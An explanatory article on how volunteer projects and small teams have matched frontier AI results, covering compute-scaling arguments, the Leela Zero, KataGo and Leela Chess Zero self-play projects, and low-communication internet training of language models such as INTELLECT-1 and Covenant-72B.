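# How small teams and volunteer projects have replicated frontier AI results

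## What counts as a small group matching the frontier

A few companies produce most of the leading results in artificial intelligence. Others then try to reproduce them, including university laboratories, nonprofits, start-ups and hobbyists who lend their home computers to a shared project. These groups have made their own versions of game-playing programs, language models, image generators and systems that predict protein shapes. Their results bear on whether a small group could build the most capable AI system in the world, or whether the cost of computing rules that out.

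A frontier system is one of the most capable systems in its field at a given date. A team that matches it two years later has shown that it can catch up, but this is weaker, indirect evidence that it could reach the frontier first.

### Two expectations

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, present a simple model with both hopeful and discouraging implications for small groups. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, *f_h(i)*, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance those operations yield, so that performance *p* = *f_a(f_h(i))*. Both functions improve over time, so the price of any fixed level of performance falls (the access effect) and the performance any fixed budget can buy rises (the performance effect). Tucker and colleagues had described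 the same two effects for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

People who expect small groups to catch up rely on the access effect, in which cheaper computing lets more people train a model of a given ability. Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Ideas also spread because developers publish papers and researchers change employers. MIT's Sloan business school describes work by researchers who think it reasonably likely that a large share of the world's population could have access to powerful models as computers get cheaper.

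The performance effect makes it hard for small groups to keep up. Whatever makes training cheaper for a university makes it cheaper for Google too, and Google can spend the saving on a larger model. Returns to computing also diminish steeply. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, is proportional to the training computation raised to the power −0.05, provided that the developer chooses the model's size well and has enough data. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The extra computing can still be worth buying, because a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in what a model can do. But each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase in computation, which a group with a fixed budget soon can't afford.

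Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. The essay concludes that cleverer methods, copied ideas or the use of rivals' models probably could not make up a tenfold difference, though its author admits that the evidence is limited. Richer developers also have talented researchers, and they can copy from poorer ones.

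The two expectations are compatible, since followers could eventually reach every level that the leaders reach while the leaders stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues predict this where everyone has equal access to improvements and performance has no ceiling. Either condition can fail. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra money buys almost no improvement there and latecomers catch up. A leader that keeps its best methods secret widens its lead, while releasing a trained model narrows it because others then get the result without paying for the training.

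Access to advanced AI depends heavily on which kinds of capability require large models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT FutureTech research group, expects a natural monopoly of a few companies or countries if only large models have advanced capabilities. If small models have them too, he expects the technology to spread widely, including to poorer countries and cybercriminals.

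### What training consumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of data. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next token. Anyone who has the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download are called open weights.

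Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining, usually the more expensive stage, produces a base model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then trains the model further on chosen examples, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program rewards its successes. A small team that downloads a base model and does only the post-training may get impressive results on a small budget, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining.

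The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models of the common transformer design there is a convenient rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derive the figure of six operations per weight per token by counting. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards to find each weight's share of the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. The count leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller formula, which reduces to the same count when the model is large or the text is short.

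In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, calculated the training compute of several recent models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, uses about 48.9 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six gives 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need to run continuously for a little over 300 years to do that much computation. The calculation uses only the active parameters because DeepSeek V4 Pro is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Counting every stored weight would overstate the compute.

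The rule covers one training run, but a project also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can learn from the leaders' public results, spend much more on experiments than on their final runs.

The next requirement is data, much of which is public. Some groups also generate their own, for example through self-play, in which a program plays games against itself and produces as many game records as computing time allows. Outsiders seldom get the recipe a developer used to select and mix its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A group that can download a model's weights may therefore be unable to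 recreate the model.

Small groups also need know-how, which is harder to price. Magic says its first attempts to scale up kept failing in many different ways, and that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. The company now tests each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute. A group that can afford only the smallest of the three can't run that test, so having less compute also limits what it can learn. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a common case in which a team gets a hundred advanced chips for three months, through a research grant or a company's spare capacity, picks a model size arbitrarily, and six months later has a model that nobody uses.

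### How a capability spreads

Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, research that he carried out mostly in 2022. He distinguished four routes by which a model, a dataset or a method gets from one developer to another:

- Open publication: the original developers make the thing public, or let someone else do so.
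- Replication: another group trains a model with an identical architecture from random starting weights, and its performance differs from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks (standard tests).
- Incremental research: a group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

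He left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part so far.

The definition of replication is demanding mainly because it requires random starting weights, which excludes any model built on someone else's. Cottier calls the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta described its OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower on average over the fourteen benchmarks on which both models had results, so it only just qualifies. With a 1% threshold, he would have counted no successful replications of GPT-3.

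Replication was also rare. Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class that preceded OPT-175B and came from incremental research, in which developers tried to improve on earlier work rather than copy it. Small groups have a further reason to avoid strict copying, since it commits them to the original's computing costs when a cheaper method might work.

Distillation, which has since become important, does not fit the list well. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is possible even if the stronger model's owner publishes nothing, as long as it sells access. Epoch AI treats distillation as a separate way of keeping up and considers it the most promising one for developers with little computing power.

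### Three degrees of matching

Claims that a small team has "matched" a famous system can mean very different things. Strict replication, in Cottier's sense, shows the most about a group's own abilities because the group has to carry out the whole process. A group can also match a system's performance by other means, either on a broad set of tests or on a single test. Matching it on a single test is by far the easiest of the three.

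Scores that Epoch AI collected for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, show how misleading one test can be. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and the model compared with it is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on R1's outputs.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled 7-billion model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
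| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 49.1% | 22.4 |
| AIME (a harder mathematics competition) | 79.8% | 55.5% | 24.3 |

The MATH scores alone make the small model look nearly as good as R1, because R1 is close to the maximum on that test and there is little room for a difference to appear.

The result also depends on the stage of training at which models are compared. Magic says that its model equals the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The company made this comparison itself, by measuring how well each model predicts text withheld from Magic's training data. The advantage varies with the text, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematical problems. After a short run of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, against 65% for the finished DeepSeek V4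 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Magic presumes that the other developers spent far more on reinforcement learning, which would put its model at a disadvantage. Still, matching a base model falls short of matching a finished system, and V4 Pro was itself well behind the frontier on those problems.

### Who counts as small

A small group means volunteers, a university team, a nonprofit or a small company with far less money and computing power than the frontier developer it follows. This excludes Meta. It also excludes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, even though Chinese developers of this kind have much less computing power than the American leaders. Training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took nearly a hundred times the 10²³ FLOP that Cottier set as the minimum for a model of GPT-3's class, and he found that even this minimum was beyond most groups. These companies are relevant here as suppliers.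 Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot gained ground with cheap open models that customers can adapt, and small groups can adapt them too.

Being new doesn't make a company small either. Reflection AI, the American start-up in that report, has made billion-dollar deals for computing power. Headcount is an even worse guide. In October 2026 a San Francisco start-up called Mirendil announced that one researcher had pretrained a coding model of between 100 and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months for under $10 million. It said the researcher directed AI agents that wrote over 99% of the code. The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), doubted that the barrier had come down much. Chen, in *Mirendil’s $1 Billion Series A Tests Whether Small Teams Can Run Frontier …*, reports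 that on 12 November the company said it had raised $1 billion. If the claim about the training run holds up, it shows that such a run can need very few people, but it is little evidence of what people without money can do.

Some cases are borderline. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM, an open model similar to GPT-3. Many of its members were academics who volunteered, but the company Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French state provided a supercomputer. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its class came from a company with more than $10 million or from such a company's partnership with universities or state bodies. The Swiss public consortium that Mozilla describes is borderline for a similar reason, since it may have had few researchers but trained its national model on public supercomputers.

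Stability AI is hard to classify for another reason. It was a start-up with money to spend on computing, and it sponsored computing for volunteers and university researchers, so in some projects it counts as a supplier. Cottier named it as a developer that might plausibly catch up with the leaders in certain fields. It is better to include such cases and record who paid for the computing, because excluding them all would discard much of the best work, and including them without comment would credit small groups with resources they never had.

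### Four questions for each case

What did the group match? The answer has to name the original system and the test, and say whether the group trained from scratch.

A small group's lag should be measured from the date when the frontier system first reached the level the group matched, which may be well before anyone outside the lab knew. DeepMind had its language model Gopher in December 2020 and published the paper a year later, so a lag measured from the paper would be a year too short.

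The price of the final training run, which developers like to quote, can be a small part of what a group spends in total. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's whole computing bill for GPT-3 was about four times the cost of the final run. Donated cluster time costs a group nothing but still has a market price, so the amount the group paid and the market price of the computing it used need separate entries.

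A small group may have received not only computing time from others but also weights, data, training code or the original developer's published settings. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to copy GPT-3, took its training settings from OpenAI's paper, which Cottier estimates saved it about a month.

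## Volunteers' computers and self-play: Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Hobbyists could not easily repeat this. AlphaGo had first learned from hundreds of thousands of expert games, and *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that the difficulty of obtaining so many games delayed attempts to copy it.

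DeepMind removed that obstacle on 18 October 2017, when it announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of training the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it had overtaken AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

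The volunteer project Leela Zero set out to replicate AlphaGo Zero in Go. A second volunteer project, Leela Chess Zero, adapted Leela Zero's software to try to replicate, in chess, AlphaZero, a more general DeepMind program from December 2017.

### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v*, between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win), that estimates the game's result.

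To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations one line at a time, 1,600 of them per move according to slides by Facebook AI Research. At each position along a line it has to pick a move to explore. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that his own program, KataGo, uses. It picks the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

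Here *V* is the average estimated result of the lines that have gone through the move so far, and *P* is the network's initial probability for it. Suppose the search has run 100 lines. Of these, 80 went through move A, which has *V* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.5, so its total is about 0.62. Only 9 went through move B, which has *V* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.2, and its total is 0.72. The search therefore tries B next, although A looks better so far. If B turns out badly, its *V* falls and the search goes back to A.

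Once the search ends, the program calculates each move's share of the visits, written *π*. These shares are usually a better guide than the network's first guess *p*, because the search has looked ahead. The program picks its move according to *π* and keeps playing until the game ends in a win (*z* = +1) or a loss (*z* = −1). It then saves every position, with its visit shares and the game's final result, as a training example.

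The last step is to update the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero does this. A training program adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, a sum over the possible moves, is smallest when *p* equals *π*, so reducing it brings the network's first guess closer to what the search would have chosen. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The updated network then guides a new round of games, and its better first guesses improve the search.

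*Chessformer* (2026) describes this as repeated distillation. The stronger model here is an earlier version of the same network combined with search, so nobody needs access to someone else's system.

### Why volunteers can share the work

Playing the games takes by far the most computation, as *Chessformer* notes, because each position typically requires hundreds of network evaluations. DeepMind had already separated playing from training for AlphaZero, using 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them.

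The games are also independent of one another. A computer that has the rules and a recent copy of the network can play a whole game without communicating with the others, and if its owner switches it off, the project loses one unfinished game. The games don't all have to come from the latest network. KataGo, for example, trained on samples from a pool of recent positions that grew to about 22 million.

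Finally, the record of a finished game is small enough to send easily over a home internet connection. In Leela Zero's training format, each position takes a few kilobytes of text, which record the stones on the board over the last eight moves, whose turn it is, the visit shares and the result. At AlphaGo Zero's settings, a game of 200 moves requires about 320,000 network evaluations, but its record is roughly a megabyte before compression. Language-model training is harder to split among volunteers' computers because the machines have to keep combining their changes to one set of weights.

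Leela Zero therefore split the loop between volunteers and the project. Volunteers downloaded a program that connected to the project's server, played games in the background and uploaded the results after each one. The project trained new networks centrally on the games the server collected, then sent the networks to the volunteers.

The weak point of this design is its central training, because hundreds of volunteers' computers are of little use if nobody can turn their games into a new network. In June 2019 the sister project in chess had to move its training to temporary cloud machines because its main training server was down (Leela Chess Zero, *What's going on with training!*, 2019).

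### From 1,700 years to three

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian engineer, released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, one week after DeepMind's announcement. He had not played Go for many years and had never been good at it, but he had written Deep Sjeng, a chess program that won two world championships. His code followed the AlphaGo Zero paper closely, and Leela Zero's documentation calls it an open-source AlphaGo Zero "for all intents and purposes". DeepMind had not published the trained weights, and the documentation estimates that recomputing them would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware.

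Volunteers began contributing on 10 November. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), Pascutto said he had expected perhaps ten enthusiasts to run the program and that the number was generally over 500. Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reports that about 500 people connected each day, with never fewer than 200 at once.

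Split among 500 machines, 1,700 years of computation would take 3.4 years. The project ran for about three years and three months, until it shut down on 15 February 2021. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the number of volunteers varied and the project later used games from a network that Facebook had trained. But the comparison shows how a few hundred people could take on a calculation that one person could not have finished alone.

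They were still much slower than DeepMind. Pascutto told Shine that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 chips, each as powerful as around four high-end graphics cards, and that his project was probably several hundred times slower. Five hundred of those cards running continuously would have been only 40 times slower than AlphaZero, so his estimate implies that the average volunteer supplied perhaps a tenth of one card's computing power. That is plausible for older home computers that people also used for other things.

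Leela Zero saved much computation by starting with tiny networks. Programmers describe the size of such a network by its number of blocks, which are groups of layers, and channels, which are the separate features it calculates at each point on the board. Leela Zero began with one block of 8 channels (1x8) and ended with 40 blocks of 256 channels (40x256). Wu uses a rough rule that the computation needed for one evaluation is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels. By this rule, an evaluation with the last network took about 41,000 times as much computation as one with the first. Early networks play badly whatever their size, so generating the first games with a large one would have wasted computation.

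After four months Leela Zero was beating Chinese professionals, including some national champions, on the online Go platform Yike Weiqi. It also made very amateurish mistakes in those games, according to Shine. By May 2018 Pascutto was sure it had surpassed humans, and he said it beat strong professionals while running on a home desktop. That was a little over two years after AlphaGo beat Lee and seven months after the publication of AlphaGo Zero.

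Pascutto earned nothing from the project. Google and Microsoft provided some of the computing, though not as deliberate sponsors. The documentation pointed volunteers to instructions for running the program on free trials of the two companies' cloud services.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017 and published 50 of its games against itself. As *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out, players could see only the moves that AlphaGo had finally chosen. With Leela Zero and the study tools that programmers built around it, players could also see which other moves the program had considered and how it rated each position, and try out their own ideas against it.

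### Comparing programs that never met

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody outside the company could play Leela Zero against it. Any claim that the two were equally strong has to rely on an indirect comparison, and the most useful intermediary is ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. Facebook has far too much money to count as a small group, but it published the code and trained network in May 2018.

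Facebook trained ELF on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Facebook AI Research's paper *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that the program then won 20–0 against four of the world's top 30 professionals, using a single GPU while the humans had unlimited time. It also calls the program's 20-block network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. This is reasonable, because Facebook used a similar method and published 20 million games, about as many as the 21 million from which AlphaZero learned Go. The wins over professionals add less support than they seem to, since any program well above human level would have won those games.

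Wu later played many of Leela Zero's networks against one another and against ELF, with the same number of search steps per move. The last several Leela Zero networks in his sample were much stronger than ELF. If ELF was about as strong as DeepMind's 20-block networks, Leela Zero surpassed those networks too.

The comparison favours Leela Zero in one respect, because its final network had twice as many blocks as ELF's and so each search step took about twice as much computing. It is also weak evidence about AlphaGo Zero at its best. According to the slides by Facebook AI Research, the three-day version had 20 blocks and learned from 4.9 million games, whereas the 40-day version had 40 blocks, learned from 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Leela Zero probably matched the three-day version, but it is unknown whether it matched the 40-day version.

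Leela Zero does not quite qualify as a strict replication either. Its network takes 18 inputs instead of AlphaGo Zero's 17, to correct a slight imbalance that made the edge of the board easier to detect when playing Black. No one can check whether Leela Zero meets Cottier's 2% threshold, because AlphaGo Zero is unavailable for comparison.

Facebook also contributed to Leela Zero's later strength. Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF could load each other's networks, and at times the project trained on games that ELF's stronger networks had played. Wu thinks this probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have on its own. Pascutto said that Facebook's results had given the volunteers a good idea of where they would end up, and that the weaknesses they found in ELF helped them improve Leela Zero's play in handicap games. Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not repeat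 its training run even with the code, and released the 20 million games along with 1,500 intermediate networks.

### KataGo and the fifty-fold saving

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, instead made the training more efficient. His program KataGo also started from random play and used no human games. In 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs, a type of data-centre chip, it played 4.2 million games and became stronger than ELF. KataGo won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF.

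Wu calculates that KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years and ELF about 74, roughly 50 times as much. ELF's figure depends on how long its training lasted, and the sources differ on this. Wu counts 13 to 14 days up to the point from which Facebook took its final network, Facebook's project page gives 15 days, and *ELF OpenGo* gives nine. At nine days, ELF would have used about 35 times as much GPU time as KataGo. Wu also estimated how many network evaluations each program's games had required, adjusted for network size, and again found a factor of about 50.

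To find out where the saving came from, he repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time, and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point and the final score | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1.55× |
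| Varying the length of the search | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration with pruning | 1.25× |

A game of Go ends in a single win or loss, which gives the network very little information about where it went wrong. KataGo's most effective technique is to train the network to also predict which player will own each point on the board and the margin of victory. If the network misjudges one corner, the error shows up in its predictions for that corner.

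Varying the length of the search also makes better use of each game. Long searches help a network learn which moves to play, but it learns to predict the winner better from many games, even if they are slightly worse. KataGo therefore ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the others, so it could finish more games in the same time. It trained only on the turns with a full search.

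Global pooling provides parts of the network with averages and maximum values from the whole board. Without it, the network mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Forced exploration makes the search try some unpromising moves a minimum number of times in case they turn out to be good. The program then removes the wasted tries from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to play bad moves.

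The six factors multiply to about 9, which leaves more than a five-fold saving unexplained. Wu suspects the two-day runs understate the benefit, since several techniques became more useful as training went on. He attributes some of the rest to differences in software and infrastructure, but he did not have the resources to rebuild ELF's or AlphaZero's system to check.

Wu puts KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero at about ten-fold and considers this conservative, because he did not include the games Leela Zero received from ELF in its total. However, bugs had slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run. The volunteers had to discover such problems as they went, while Wu could build on several years of other people's published work.

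KataGo's techniques made self-play practical for individuals. Several people used Wu's code to reach strong amateur level from scratch on a single GPU within days. But KataGo's later networks took over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), about 29 times as much as the original run. KataGo also has its own volunteer project, which was still active in March 2026, when its training site announced a strong new network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on the project's public games.

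### Leela Chess Zero

Chess offered a better benchmark than Go, because anyone could use Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human. In DeepMind's 2017 match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero had learned chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself.

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish programmer, started Leela Chess Zero after a Leela Zero user had written a first chess version that did not work. He announced the project in January 2018. Albert Silver (2018) interviewed him that April in *Leela Chess Zero*, when volunteers' computers had played 8.2 million games. Linscott put the program's rating between 2600 and 2800, against about 3300 for Stockfish. These ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%. The program could already beat grandmasters in fast games, but it overlooked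 simple tactics.

He also said that DeepMind's paper left out details, including a change to the part of the network that outputs moves, which turned out to be critical in chess. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that such gaps make a successful copy more valuable as evidence. A group that runs the original code may reproduce its mistakes, whereas volunteers who have to write their own code test whether the published method works. This is a good reason to trust the method, although a successful copy can't show exactly how strong AlphaZero was.

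Leela Chess Zero reached Stockfish's level within a year. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists the program's results in the Top Chess Engine Championship, whose two best programs meet in a 100-game final. Leela lost to Stockfish by 49½ to 50½ in February 2019, then won by 53½ to 46½ in May, about 17 months after DeepMind published AlphaZero. It won again in April 2020, by 52½ to 47½, and Stockfish took the next title.

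Leela Chess Zero had probably also caught up with AlphaZero by 2019, although this depends on how much Stockfish had improved between their matches against it. AlphaZero's score in the 100-game match corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over Stockfish 8. In a 1,000-game match, which Tanksley and Wunsch cite, it won 155 games and lost 6, a lead of about 50 points. Leela Chess Zero's win in May 2019 corresponds to a lead of about 25 points over a newer Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero would therefore have been level if Stockfish had gained between 25 and 75 points since version 8, which is a modest gain for a program under constant development. The estimate is rough because the matches used different hardware and, as Silver and colleagues point out, frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess.

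In 2022 the project replaced the convolutional network used in AlphaZero's design with a transformer, the design that most language models use. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to connect opposite sides of the board. In a transformer, every square can draw on every other square in a single layer, which suits chess because a queen can cross the board in one move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examined a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, which treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token.

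Monroe and Chalmers (2024) report in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that their transformer, the Chessformer, clearly outperforms AlphaZero in playing strength and puzzle solving with one-eighth of the computation. This comparison is also indirect, because they could not have played against AlphaZero itself. Leela Chess Zero used features of the same design in a training run in April 2024. For the experiments in the paper *Chessformer*, researchers later trained small networks directly on the games from that run, so they did not have to generate their own.

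## Training language models over the internet

Leela Zero's volunteers could each generate training games independently on their own computers, but pretraining a language model has no comparable task to distribute. The text already exists, so nearly all the computation goes into adjusting the weights.

Developers divide pretraining among many chips. In the simplest arrangement, each machine has a full copy of the model. At every step, each machine calculates proposed weight changes, called gradients, from a different share of the text. The machines then average the gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps their copies identical.

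### Twenty gigabytes at every step

A model with 10 billion parameters has 10 billion gradients. At 2 bytes each, they take up 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits. Sending them once over a 100 Mbit/s internet line takes 1,600 seconds, almost 27 minutes.

The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, in 2024. The figures in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) imply that training took about 93,000 steps. At 1,600 seconds a step, the sending alone would have taken 4.7 years. The usual way of averaging would roughly double that, because it moves about twice the volume over each machine's line (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Machines in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, so they need only a second or so a step.

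The problem is worse for larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 Mbit/s and calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years. Ordinary training software also waits for every machine at each step, so one volunteer switching off a computer can halt the whole run.

In 2020, the *FAQ* of the volunteer collective EleutherAI gave three reasons against pooling home computers to train its models. The calculations in training were too dense and sensitive to split up across them. The group could not realistically attract enough contributors to exceed the computing power it already had, and nobody had an affordable defence against contributors who sent in false results. EleutherAI called the problem unsolved and invited anyone with expertise to get in touch.

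In 2021, a community of volunteers completed a small training run on consumer hardware in 22 days. A standard server with eight V100 chips would have needed over three months, so the volunteers together did the work of about four such servers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews this project and other work that *Agora*'s developers build on.

### Many steps, then one exchange

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It lets machines train separately for a while before they compare results. Each round has five steps:

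1. Every machine starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Machine *i* trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for *H* steps. It ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. It calculates the difference θ − θᵢ, which condenses all *H* steps into one number per weight.
4. The machines exchange these differences, usually in compressed form, and average them to get Δ.
5. Every machine uses Δ to update θ, and the next round begins from the result.

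The update in step 5 uses momentum, which adds part of the change from earlier rounds. A "machine" here can be a whole server or data centre, whose chips still exchange gradients at every step over fast local links.

For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect set *H* to 100 and sent each difference as a single byte. In the example above, each machine would send 100 × 20 = 2,000 gigabytes over 100 ordinary steps. With DiLoCo it sends 10 gigabytes once, which is 200 times less and takes 800 seconds on the same line. The total sending time falls from 4.7 years to less than nine days. Jaghouar and colleagues claim a 400-fold saving because they compare their method with gradients of 4 bytes instead of 2.

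Later methods compress the exchange much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used one of them, SparseLoCo. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the value of each change and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send the full differences at 4 bytes each. Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. With this method, a machine in the 10-billion-parameter example would upload about 0.27 gigabytes every 30 steps, which takes 22 seconds.

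The saving makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is not quite what ordinary training would have produced. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss occurred with each further eightfold increase, a network of 10,000 machines would need six times the compute of a centralised run.

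### Runs on pooled data-centre chips

INTELLECT-1 trained on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. Training ran on up to 14 servers at a time across North America, Europe and Asia. Each server had eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, so contributors could not have taken part with an ordinary home computer. The 30 contributors included companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and people listed in the acknowledgements only by online pseudonyms.

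The servers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. When all of them were in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds, so they spent 96% of their time training. When servers in Europe and Asia were included, an exchange took 469 seconds and the share of time spent training fell to 83%. Training could continue when servers joined or left one at a time, but when 4 of the 12 disappeared at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

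INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored six points below LLaMA-7B. Overall, it roughly matched the weakest of the models Meta had published 21 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a Qwen model from the same period trained with similar compute, which suggests that limited compute held it back more than slow connections did.

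Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI presented in March 2026, is much larger. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 data-centre chips. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, 17 on average, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. In each round, participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

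The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the download limit of 500 Mbit/s per node that Lidin and colleagues state. Each participant had to download up to 20 files of about 2 gigabytes each, and downloading 20 would take over ten minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each chip rather than to each participant.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so Covenant AI needed to guard against false results, a protection EleutherAI had found missing. A program called a validator measures whether a participant's update improves the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also checks that the update helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, to catch anyone who copies another participant's work. Participants earn rewards for good contributions through the Bittensor blockchain, so they are more like paid suppliers than like Leela Zero's volunteers.

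| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3% | 75.9% | 80.4% |

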